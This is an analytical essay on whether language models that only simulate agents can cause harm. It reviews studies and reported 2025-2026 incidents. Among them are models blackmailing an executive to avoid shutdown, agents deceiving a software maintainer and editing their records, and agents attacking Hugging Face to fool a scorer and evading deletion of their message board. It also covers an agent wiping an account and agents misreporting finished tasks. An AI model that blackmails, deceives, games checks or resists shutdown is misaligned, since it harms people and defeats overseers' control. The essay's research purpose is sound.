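Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Some features in post-trained models have no counterpart in the base model. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these make up under 1% of all features and often concern things like refusing requests. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, and it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. This looks more like a set of habits learned from the reward than the behavior of a stock villain, although a sly character who cuts corners would also fit.

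The amount of reinforcement learning probably matters a lot. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, so their pursuit of a win can't come from a character learned from human writing. Marks and colleagues think language models mostly reuse their characters because this is an easy way to satisfy post-training, which rewards them for talking like a helpful and knowledgeable person. They expect reuse to become less of an advantage if developers train models on tasks unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew considerably, but they are unsure whether that will last.

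The process that chooses which character to play could also have a goal, even if neither the character nor the network as a whole has that goal. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users talking. It might learn to play a flatterer with one user and a quarrelsome rival with another, depending on which holds that user's attention. Neither character wants to prolong the conversation, but the choice between them serves that goal. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, this selection process together with its training would look like an agent, even though every line the chatbot wrote was in character.

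Deception could arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then conceal what it knows, although neither character says anything false. Someone who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss this second kind of deception.

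## Whether simulated agency is enough to cause harm

Nobody loses money when a language model writes a story about a swindler, but people may if the same model emails them as a swindler. Shanahan and colleagues therefore warn against taking too much comfort in the idea that chatbots only play roles. They conclude that a chatbot role-playing an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. In a more everyday example, a user deceived by a chatbot into sending real money to a real bank account would find little consolation in knowing that it was only playing a part.

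The reasoning behind this goes roughly as follows:

1. When people connect a model to email, code or money, its outputs become actions.
2. The effects of an action don't depend on whether its source has real goals.
3. A simulated agent can choose actions as well as the agent it imitates.
4. It can keep to one goal for long enough to matter.
5. So a system that only simulates an agent can do the harm that a real agent with the same goal and the same access would do.

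### From text to action

The first premise is true of ordinary products. When Shanahan and colleagues wrote in May 2023, developers had recently given chatbots calculators, calendars and access to websites. Companies now sell agents that edit files and run code. The connection can also be a person instead of software. In the bank example, the user believes the chatbot and makes the transfer.

How much harm follows depends on what the connection allows. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to two sceptics about AI risk, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital. In 2012, faulty code in its trading programs made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million, or nearly $10 million a minute. The losses can be explained without supposing that the programs wanted to ruin the firm. If the losses came at a steady rate, a rule that halted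 trading after a loss of $1 million would have stopped the programs in about six seconds.

People can make this premise false by leaving a model unconnected, or weaken it by limiting what the model can spend, send or delete. They have less control over the other three premises.

### Whether the motive has to be real

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher John Searle wrote that there is no real danger of computers rising up and killing people by themselves, because such machines have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He argued that a malicious superintelligence is frightening only if its malice is real, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers running programs aren't conscious.

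Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replies that the danger lies in a machine's behaviour, whether or not the machine is conscious. Google, for example, has put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe. A computer that can fly an aeroplane can also crash it, so Searle half concedes the point when he asks who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes and drive cars.

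Searle also found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight. He thought it unrealistic only to expect that computers would set out to do this on their own, because of their own beliefs and desires. These two cases leave out goals that nobody programmed and that no machine consciously wants. For example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank after it was trained on bad advice about cars, and one can explain this without supposing that the model felt any malice.

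Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, describes another way harm can arise without malice. If a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program schedules deliveries to minimise the average delay, and its objective doesn't include drivers' rest. If less rest means faster deliveries, the program will cut rest as far as it can.

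MIRI gives the example of a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where the chess computer Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush them. This person would want to know which moves Deep Blue tends to make and how good it is at making them. Knowing whether it "really" plays chess, which Searle denied, would not help them survive.

One can also express the second premise as a claim about probability. Let $A$ be an action, $E$ its effects, and $G$ whether the source has real goals. The premise is that

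$$P(E \mid A, G) = P(E \mid A)$$

so once we know what the action was, learning about the source's goals tells us nothing more about its effects. Suppose a bank receives an instruction to send £50,000 abroad, with the right password. Its computers will treat the instruction in the same way whether it came from an embezzler or from a language model writing as one.

People are less consistent than bank computers, since someone might pay a human blackmailer but ignore a chatbot that sends the same threat. But the difference depends on what the victim believes about the source, so a chatbot that the victim mistakes for a person will be just as frightening. The equation also covers only one action at a time. A source with real goals might do something different next, so the argument needs its other premises.

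### Simulated storms and simulated sums

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave us wet, or a simulated fire to burn the house down. He thinks it is just as strange to expect a simulation of mental processes to have them. It would be natural to extend this argument to actions and say that a simulated theft takes nobody's money.

Searle's own argument doesn't support this extension. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and passes back symbols that happen to be excellent answers. Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. But the answers can still have effects outside the room. If one tells a bank to make a payment, the bank can make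 it, even though the person in the room doesn't understand the message.

He also considers a version in which the room is inside a robot's skull and some of the symbols move the robot's arms and legs. He denies that the robot understands anything, even though it moves.

*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, replies that a computer simulation of addition is addition, and a simulation of a chess game is a chess game. Even the case of storms is less clear, because a Hollywood storm made with sprinklers and wind machines does wet the actors. Russell and Norvig leave open whether mental processes are more like storms or addition, because the answer depends on one's theory of the mind.

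The question is easier to answer for actions. A set of numbers describing a storm isn't a storm, because a storm consists of moving air and water. But anything that gets from two and two to four has added them. A bank payment is much more like addition, because the money in an account is a record, and a payment changes the record. The same is true of sending an email, deleting a file or ordering shares. An action such as opening a valve is like the Hollywood storm, because the computer has to drive machinery. Acting through a computer resembles Searle's storm only if nothing connects the simulation to the outside world, as when a character in a story robs a bank.

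Russell and Norvig add that origin sometimes matters. A perfect copy of a Picasso isn't a Picasso. Origin matters for some actions too, since a signature is valid only if the right person makes it. A court might order the recipient of an unauthorised payment to return it, but by then the money will have moved and the recipient may have spent it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains another reply to Searle, that a running program is a physical system of causes and effects as well as a set of symbols. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: a recipe is only a string of symbols, symbols aren't enough to make anything crumbly, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. The conclusion is false because a recipe has physical effects when a cook follows it. Similarly, we can't infer that a system will have no effects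 from the fact that it is only running a program, though this doesn't prove that the program understands anything.

### How well a simulated agent can choose

The third premise is too strong. A character's abilities come from the model that generates it, so describing a character as the world's best safe-cracker won't by itself make it one. An imitation can also sound like an expert without having the expert's knowledge. For example, the beginners who followed language models' advice in the laboratory got explanations that read well but were sometimes wrong in the details.

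However, some roles are hard to play without the skill. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a malicious user prompting a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model has to keep track of what each buyer knows, so that it lies to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. If it succeeds, it cheats the buyers as effectively as a human dealer would.

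Small differences in skill also matter more in longer plans. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and a real expert gets each step right with probability 0.99 while a simulated expert does so with probability 0.95. The real expert completes the plan with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, but the simulated one does so with probability only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If the simulation can detect each failure and retry that step once, its chance of getting past a step rises to $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$. Its chance of completing the plan then rises to about 0.95, which is higher than that of a real expert who gets only one attempt at each step.

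Retrying works only if a failure doesn't prevent another attempt. Someone can rerun a program that crashed, but a bank that suspects fraud may freeze the account after the first attempt. A simulated agent is therefore most dangerous in tasks that the model already does well and where mistakes go unnoticed. Even a mediocre swindler can empty someone's savings, so a simulated agent can cause harm without matching the agent it imitates.

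### Whether a character lasts

There is good reason to doubt that a role a model takes on by chance will last. A human embezzler who wants a new house will probably still want it next month, but each new line of a conversation can change the character a model is playing. The model may also drop the character because the story seems to have ended, or because post-training pulls it back towards its usual assistant role.

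Suppose that at each step of a task, a character has a 2% chance of dropping its goal and never returning to it. The chance that it still has the goal is about half after 35 steps and 13% after 100. But scaffolds usually put the goal back into the prompt at every step. If this cuts the chance of dropping it to 0.1% per step, the character has a 90% chance of still having the goal after 100 steps.

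The scaffold repeats the goal its user chose, which helps someone who sets up the system to swindle people. It doesn't repeat a harmful goal that appears partway through an ordinary task. Such a goal could last if the model writes it into its notes and later reads them, but the user's instructions are also in the context and will usually steer the model away from it.

How long a character has to last depends on the harm. Sending money takes a single step. Hiding a theft from auditors might take hundreds, and seizing power over a country would presumably take far more. Even an unstable character can last long enough in some runs if there are many of them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks of 100 steps each, and a harmful character appears at the start of one in 1,000. Then 10 runs begin with that character. If the model has a 2% chance of dropping it at each step, we would expect about one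 run to keep it to the end.

Drift doesn't make simulated characters safe, because helpful characters drift too. The Bing chatbot threatened users even though its designers had meant it to be polite.

Another objection is that a role has no stake in success. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot acts but doesn't act *for itself*, and that there is "no-one at home" who needs to survive. A stake keeps people going when they are tired, bored or afraid, but a program doesn't need one to keep going. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov even though it had nothing to gain from winning.

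A stake can also hold people back. Fear of prison deters many would-be embezzlers. A character might imitate this fear, and the threat of prison would then affect what it does, but the system running it can't go to prison.

How much harm a model could do by acting like a threatened person depends on how it is deployed. A chatbot that can only reply to one user can do much less than a frightened person, who can use their hands. A model with access to bank accounts and thousands of copies running at once might do much more. A threatened person or model might also respond without violence, since people in danger often plead, hide or run away, and the training text includes those reactions too.

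With these qualifications, a weaker form of the argument succeeds. A system that only simulates an agent can cause serious harm without having goals of its own if it has enough access, the task is within the model's abilities, and the model stays in character long enough to cause the harm.

### Characters that act on the model

Some people in online discussions of AI safety think that simulation might be dangerous even when nobody sets out to build an agent. A clever enough character might recognise that a language model is generating it. It could then treat both the model and the outside world as its environment. It might write whatever keeps the model generating it, and then use the model's outputs to gain influence outside. On this view, simulating the agent would only add one more barrier for it to get through.

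A cruder version does not require such insight at first. If purposeful characters are slightly better than others at steering the text towards more characters like themselves, they could gradually take it over. If the odds that such a character controls the text start at 1 to 1,000 and grow by 5% per page, they will be even after about 142 pages.

A perfect predictor wouldn't have this problem. Suppose it gives a 10% probability that the narrator of a story is a spy, and the next sentence will either raise this to 20% or rule it out, with equal chances. The average is still 10%. In general, if $c$ is a kind of character and $x_{1:t}$ the text so far, then

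$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(c \mid x_{1:t+1})\big] = P(c \mid x_{1:t})$$

as long as the program draws each word with the probability that the predictor gives it. A steady gain for the spy therefore requires the model to make errors that favour spies. Real models do make systematic errors, and the first stage of training doesn't penalise those that build up when a model reads its own output. But there is no obvious reason why they should favour scheming characters rather than, say, repetitive ones. Reinforcement learning does have the model continue its own text, so it could correct such errors, or make them worse if scheming scored well.

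A common reply is that people will deliberately build dangerous agents long before any character takes over a model by accident. They only need to write a prompt with a goal and a list of tools, and run it with some software. This order of events seems right, since companies already sell agents built this way. But accidents still matter, because agents that run for days on their own output provide the conditions in which small errors could add up. The risk is that an agent built to do one job gradually starts doing another.

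### How behaviour carries over to new situations

Even if simulated and real agency can cause the same harm, distinguishing them helps predict what a system will do next. A goal that belongs to a simulated character may not persist from one prompt to the next, as a stable preference would.

Suppose an insurance company finds that its AI system rejects too many valid claims. In one version, training rewarded low payouts, and the system acquired a stable preference for them. In another, the prompt calls the system a ruthless claims adjuster, and it plays the part. The claims department sees the same rejections in both cases, but the two explanations lead to different predictions:

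| Change | Learned preference for low payouts | Ruthless character from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt describes a fair adjuster | Keeps finding reasons to reject claims | Rejects far fewer |
| The system answers a colleague's request for a day off | Probably polite, since rudeness saves nothing | Probably harsh |

Making rejections more expensive wouldn't show as clearly whether the goal belongs to the character or is stable across characters. If each rejected claim led to an expensive appeal, and the system knew this, a preference for low payouts would give it a reason to approve more claims. But a ruthless character who cared about money would also approve more of them, because the character pursues a goal too. Testing whether the system responds to consequences therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and one has to change the character to do so.

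Real systems may be mixtures of simulator and character. Post-training can build a character into the weights so firmly that a new prompt doesn't remove it, and the system will then behave as though it had a stable preference. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

What a chatbot would do to preserve itself can depend heavily on the role it is playing. In one reported conversation, Bing told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own", because it had a duty to serve its users. This resembles the coffee robot's reason for staying in operation. But a chatbot has no single body to protect, so it is unclear what a character like this would try to save. Shanahan and colleagues list several possibilities, including the servers it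 runs on, all the copies talking to users, the copy in this conversation, and a saved record that someone could use to restart it later.

How a simulated character tries to preserve itself depends on what it identifies with. A character that identifies with the servers it runs on might try to stop engineers from replacing them, while one that identifies with a saved record might accept the replacement once it had made a backup. We can usually predict what self-preservation involves for an animal, but for a chatbot we also need to know what the prompt, the conversation and the training text suggest about what it is.

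### Which remedy works

The company could fix the ruthless adjuster by rewriting the prompt. If the character comes from training, developers could train the model on examples of an adjuster who treats people fairly. Neither fix works well for a preference that training keeps rewarding. A system rewarded for low payouts may learn to sound fair while still rejecting claims. Its developers have to change what they reward, for example by having experts check a sample of claims and scoring the system on how many it decided correctly.

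An employer can deter a dishonest employee by threatening dismissal, because the employee wants to keep the job. Telling a model that it will lose its job may instead prompt it to play a threatened machine, following examples from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina*. More training doesn't reliably prevent this. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

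To choose a remedy, developers need to find the cause, and Shanahan and colleagues suggest how to do this for false statements. Suppose a chatbot tells a buyer the wrong age for a car. If its developers regenerate the reply several times and get many different ages, the chatbot is making them up and should look the age up in the records instead. If it gives everyone the same wrong age every time, it probably learned wrong or outdated information. If it gives the wrong age only to buyers who can't check it, it is playing a dishonest dealer. Developers can find this out by posing as buyers who know different things.

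The test shows that the chatbot deceives selectively, but not whether it does so because the prompt suggested a dishonest dealer or because training rewarded sales. To find out, the testers would have to change the prompt and see whether the lies continue. Shanahan and colleagues also had in mind models without reinforcement learning. A heavily trained model might detect that it is being tested.

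Limits on access help whatever causes a system to misbehave. A company can require a person to approve any payment over £1,000 from the first day, before anyone has worked out whether the system has a bad character or a bad preference. The system will lose some of the speed that made it attractive, and thefts of £1,000 or less will still get through.

### Tools and human responsibility

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, rejects the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent rather than a tool. She holds that agents act with forethought and intention, regulate their own conduct and reflect on themselves, and that machines currently can't do these things. On her view, people use AI to reach their own goals, as they do with any other tool. She adds that when people describe agency as passing from individuals to machines, it would be more accurate to say that it passes to those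 who design and control the machines.

This is a good reason to be suspicious when a company says its AI "decided" to refuse someone's claim. Somebody chose the system, wrote its instructions and let it refuse claims without review. Timaite and Castelle had the same worry about talk of "agentic" models.

The argument about harm is compatible with Margaryan's view, because none of its premises is that the model is an agent. But calling AI a tool in her sense doesn't make it safe. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, hers could include a system that pays a thousand invoices while its owner is asleep. She also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control, but whether a particular system is under such control depends on how people have set it up.

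If a model only simulates an agent, people have to be responsible for the harm, but which people may depend on the case. Someone who prompts a model to cheat car buyers is responsible in much the same way as if they had written the fraudulent letters themselves. If a lonely user unwittingly leads a chatbot into a new role, and it then persuades them to send it money, it would be unfair to blame the user, and the company that released the chatbot is more responsible. If the role came from training, the developers were in the best position to find it. If a business gave the model unlimited access to its customers' accounts, the business could have prevented the loss most easily, whatever role the model was playing.

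Some of this would change if we discovered that a system really did act for itself. MIRI points out that if an AI system were conscious, people would have to take its welfare into account. It compares this with learning whether bears are conscious, which would affect how we ought to treat them but wouldn't obviously change the advice for avoiding an attack. Some of the blame for harm might also belong to the system, but the people who gave it access could still share that blame. An employer who gives a new recruit the company's bank password and never checks the accounts is partly to blame for a theft, even though the recruit is an agent.

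## What experiments and incidents show

In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models goals, tools and an opportunity to do harm, and many of the models took that opportunity. In the summer of 2026, agents being tested also attacked real organisations. These cases can help check the claim that a system can cause harm without a settled goal of its own, but only if it is clear why each system acted as it did.

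A model that acts harmfully may be playing a part that its prompt suggested. Training may also have given it a goal, such as getting a passing score, that it brings to every prompt. Or people may have set the task so badly that a harmful act was the obvious way to finish it. Experimenters can partly separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the model was playing a part, changing the story in the prompt should stop the harmful behavior. If it was only doing what the task seemed to require, correcting the task should stop it. If the behavior came from a goal learned in training, it should continue after both changes. More than one explanation may apply to the same case.

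### Blackmail at a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails then revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model could read and send email but had no other way to act. VentureBeat gives the share of runs in which five of the models threatened to expose him:

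| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

No real person received a threat. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic stressed that it had designed the tests to limit the models' choices, and the researchers said they had not seen this behaviour in real use. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal affairs reduced the rate of blackmail from 96% to 37%, a large drop but still a high rate for models given a direct order.

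To help separate the explanations, the researchers told models in one variation that a better model with the same goal would replace them, and some still resorted to blackmail. A model pursuing only its assigned goal would have little reason to object, because its successor would pursue the same goal, but a character based on stories about threatened machines would object anyway. However, some models wrote that they distrusted the successor's real intentions, which would give even a purely goal-directed system a reason to resist.

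The researchers also had Claude judge whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was a test. This counts against the idea that the model makes threats only because it has recognised a harmless game, but not against role-play, since a model can continue a story without saying that it is one. The comparison is also weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers choose at random what to tell the model, because whatever led Claude to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely.

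### Why the blackmail happened and what later models do

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to cover such situations. They now think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, explains that nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would.

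Role-play seems the best explanation of most of the blackmail, and two results support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and the test stayed the same, but the training had changed the model's predictions of how an AI character would behave.

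This may not explain all of the misbehavior, since Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. The improvement from training on the new documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers used only training environments meant to make the model harmless. They didn't test whether rewarding success on long, difficult tasks builds a drive to succeed. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

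heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. A perfect score can mean different things, depending on how the developers reached it. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in similar scenarios cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to pass the test.

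By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the blackmail scenario, which has been public since June 2025. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose first stage of training ended before then.

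An earlier experiment shows how much the design of a task can matter. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in the role of a decision-maker in a war or a laboratory. The model could ask a superior for permission to take the one catastrophic action available, but the superior always refused. A second model described what happened after each move, and the experiment was designed so that most outcomes were bad and no harmless action would complete the task. Most of the models chose the catastrophic action, in 13% to 99% of runs, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused in the war scenarios. The models were choosing from a list in a story where everything else had failed, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would look for such an action themselves.

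### A forged record of misconduct

In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested how a log of past misconduct affects what an agent does next. He wrote 100 short scenarios, each with three harmful actions that the model had supposedly already taken. In one, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and studied from it. The model then chose between two safe actions, such as telling the instructor, and two harmful ones, such as sharing the answers. Its instructions were sometimes neutral and sometimes also told it to stay consistent with its past conduct.

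| Model | Harmful choices, neutral instructions | Harmful choices, told to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The instruction had almost no effect without the record. When all three past actions were safe, none of the 17 models chose a harmful action more than 8% of the time. When one of the three was harmful, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action every time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so at most 3% of the time. When two were harmful, GPT-5.5's rate reached 76%.

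One would expect this of a simulator, and the larger models in a family may be better at working out which character the text describes. But the model also had an order that only the harmful actions complied with, so a badly set task explains part of the result. It explains less about the cases in which models acted worse than the order required. In a scenario about a student who had discarded inconvenient survey data, 13 models chose a harmful action. Nine of them backdated a document to make the exclusions look planned, although merely continuing would have been enough to comply.

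A harmful character can last longer in some models because its first few acts go into the log and make the next one more likely. In the experiment, when given neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always abandoned the harmful course, while DeepSeek V4 Pro continued about half the time.

Nobody carried out any of these actions, and each model made only one choice per scenario, with its written reasoning switched off where possible. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the scenarios and scored the options alone. A real agent might behave differently after seeing the effects of its first harmful act.

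### Assistants with real accounts

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines (*Agents of Chaos*). Each agent was supposed to assist its owner. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The set-up went against the software's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent.

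A researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after more pressure it offered to reset the whole account, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. Ash lost access to its mail and didn't properly check that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents disclosed private information, obeyed strangers or reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. The damage was real but mostly confined to the laboratory.

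Ash's behaviour is best explained by a badly set task and poor judgement about how much destruction was justified to protect a secret. Ash tried to satisfy the person it was talking to, but it had neither the right tool nor a reliable rule about whose wishes counted. This explanation doesn't require a villainous character or a learned drive.

The agents also showed little initiative. They could schedule their own work but rarely did, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. An agent told to check its email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. An agent can therefore wipe an account even if it is bad at pursuing goals.

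### How steadily models pursue a goal

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that somebody gives it. They tested models on the parts of a task separately, predicted how well each model could do on the whole task, and compared this with how well it did. In simplified form, the measure is

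$$G = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score by chance}}{\text{predicted score} - \text{score by chance}}$$

Suppose a model has to measure some blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Random choices would score 20, and the model's skill at measuring and stacking predicts a score of 80. If it scores 62, its goal-directedness is $G = (62 - 20)/(80 - 20) = 0.7$. It might have lost the other 18 points by measuring each block only once when more measurements would have helped. Most of the models tested fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately.

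Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents keep a goal when their surroundings push them towards another. In a stock-trading simulation, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context, similar to what Rodríguez Salgado found with forged records.

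These measurements make it less plausible that the models of 2025 pursued any assigned goal relentlessly. They don't rule out harm, because a model can do harm in a single step, such as sending a blackmail email. They also don't measure goals that nobody assigned. Developers have since trained models on much longer tasks.

### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers reported striking examples of chimpanzees combining signs. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers. The paper finds similar faults in AI research. It says that researchers rely on memorable transcripts, write prompts that lead the model towards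 misbehaviour, and use words such as "scheming" that imply beliefs and intentions. Their tests also often lack a clear hypothesis or a control condition.

Much of this applies to the blackmail test. A prompt that contains an affair, a deadline and a threat, and leaves the model little else to do, hints at the expected response, much as a teacher's hand signal does. Kutasov and colleagues nearly concede this when they explain that the model recognised the start of a dramatic story. The headline figure of 96% also doesn't measure how often an assistant would threaten someone in an ordinary office.

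The complaint about anecdotes applies less to studies that report rates and vary one condition at a time. Rodríguez Salgado reordered the answers to check that models weren't choosing by position, and combined the instruction with safe records to check that the instruction alone wasn't causing the harm. As for mentalistic language, Shapira and colleagues say that when they write that an agent "believed" something, they refer only to its behaviour and its reports. They also defend relying on individual cases, on the grounds that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, even though showing that it is safe takes many trials.

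That is a good defence of a claim about what *can* happen, but it doesn't show why it happened or how often it will. The blackmail study's claim of a fundamental risk from agents is too strong to rest on one staged scenario. A suggestive prompt is also less of an objection if the question is what a simulated agent might do, because real prompts can be suggestive too. The critics would find it harder to dismiss harmful behaviour that no experimenter had planned.

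### The attack on an open-source project

Such behaviour appeared in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges, such as finding protected data on a simulated network. AISI gave the models open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most they could do.

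In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

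A badly set task partly explains this behavior. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Role-play is harder to assess, because AISI asked the agents to act as attackers and can't yet tell how far they treated their targets as fictional. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the activity as directed at what were "in practice" real people. AISI emphasises the agent's persistence in looking for a way to reach a hard goal. Training probably strengthened that persistence, although the investigation hasn't tested this. Repeating the runs with working prompts, clear limits and a plain statement that the people are real would help show how much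 each factor contributed.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to calling the agents "rogue". People asked a system to hack and it hacked, and she thinks the word hides the human decisions that made this possible. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several companies repeatedly chose routes that nobody had authorised. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation announced similar cases on the same day. Both views fit the evidence. Mitchell focuses on the people responsible, and the pattern Hobbhahn describes is a reason to expect that careful instructions won't be enough.

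### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents at OpenAI had clearer instructions and did more damage. In July 2026 the company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and had switched off its filters against cyberattacks for these tests. About 95% of the agents involved in what followed ran an unreleased research model, and nearly all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

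In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and moved further into its systems. The investigators did not assess the full extent of the intrusion.

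Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked a company mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get around.

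Impossible tasks seem to have started the cheating. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had such tasks. But impossible tasks don't explain why agents broke a clear rule, or why they joined the attack after writing that it was unethical and outside their task.

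Training explains the agents' behaviour better than a role that arose by chance in one conversation, because such a role wouldn't keep reappearing. Researchers at OpenAI told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. According to Scientific American, the agents rebuilt their board and resumed work after OpenAI deleted it. Training had most likely strengthened a tendency to get a passing score by whatever means worked. This is an inference, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

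Wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could learn something. Recruiters on the board often chose agents that had little time left or seemed bound to fail anyway, so the sacrifice was sometimes small. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases.

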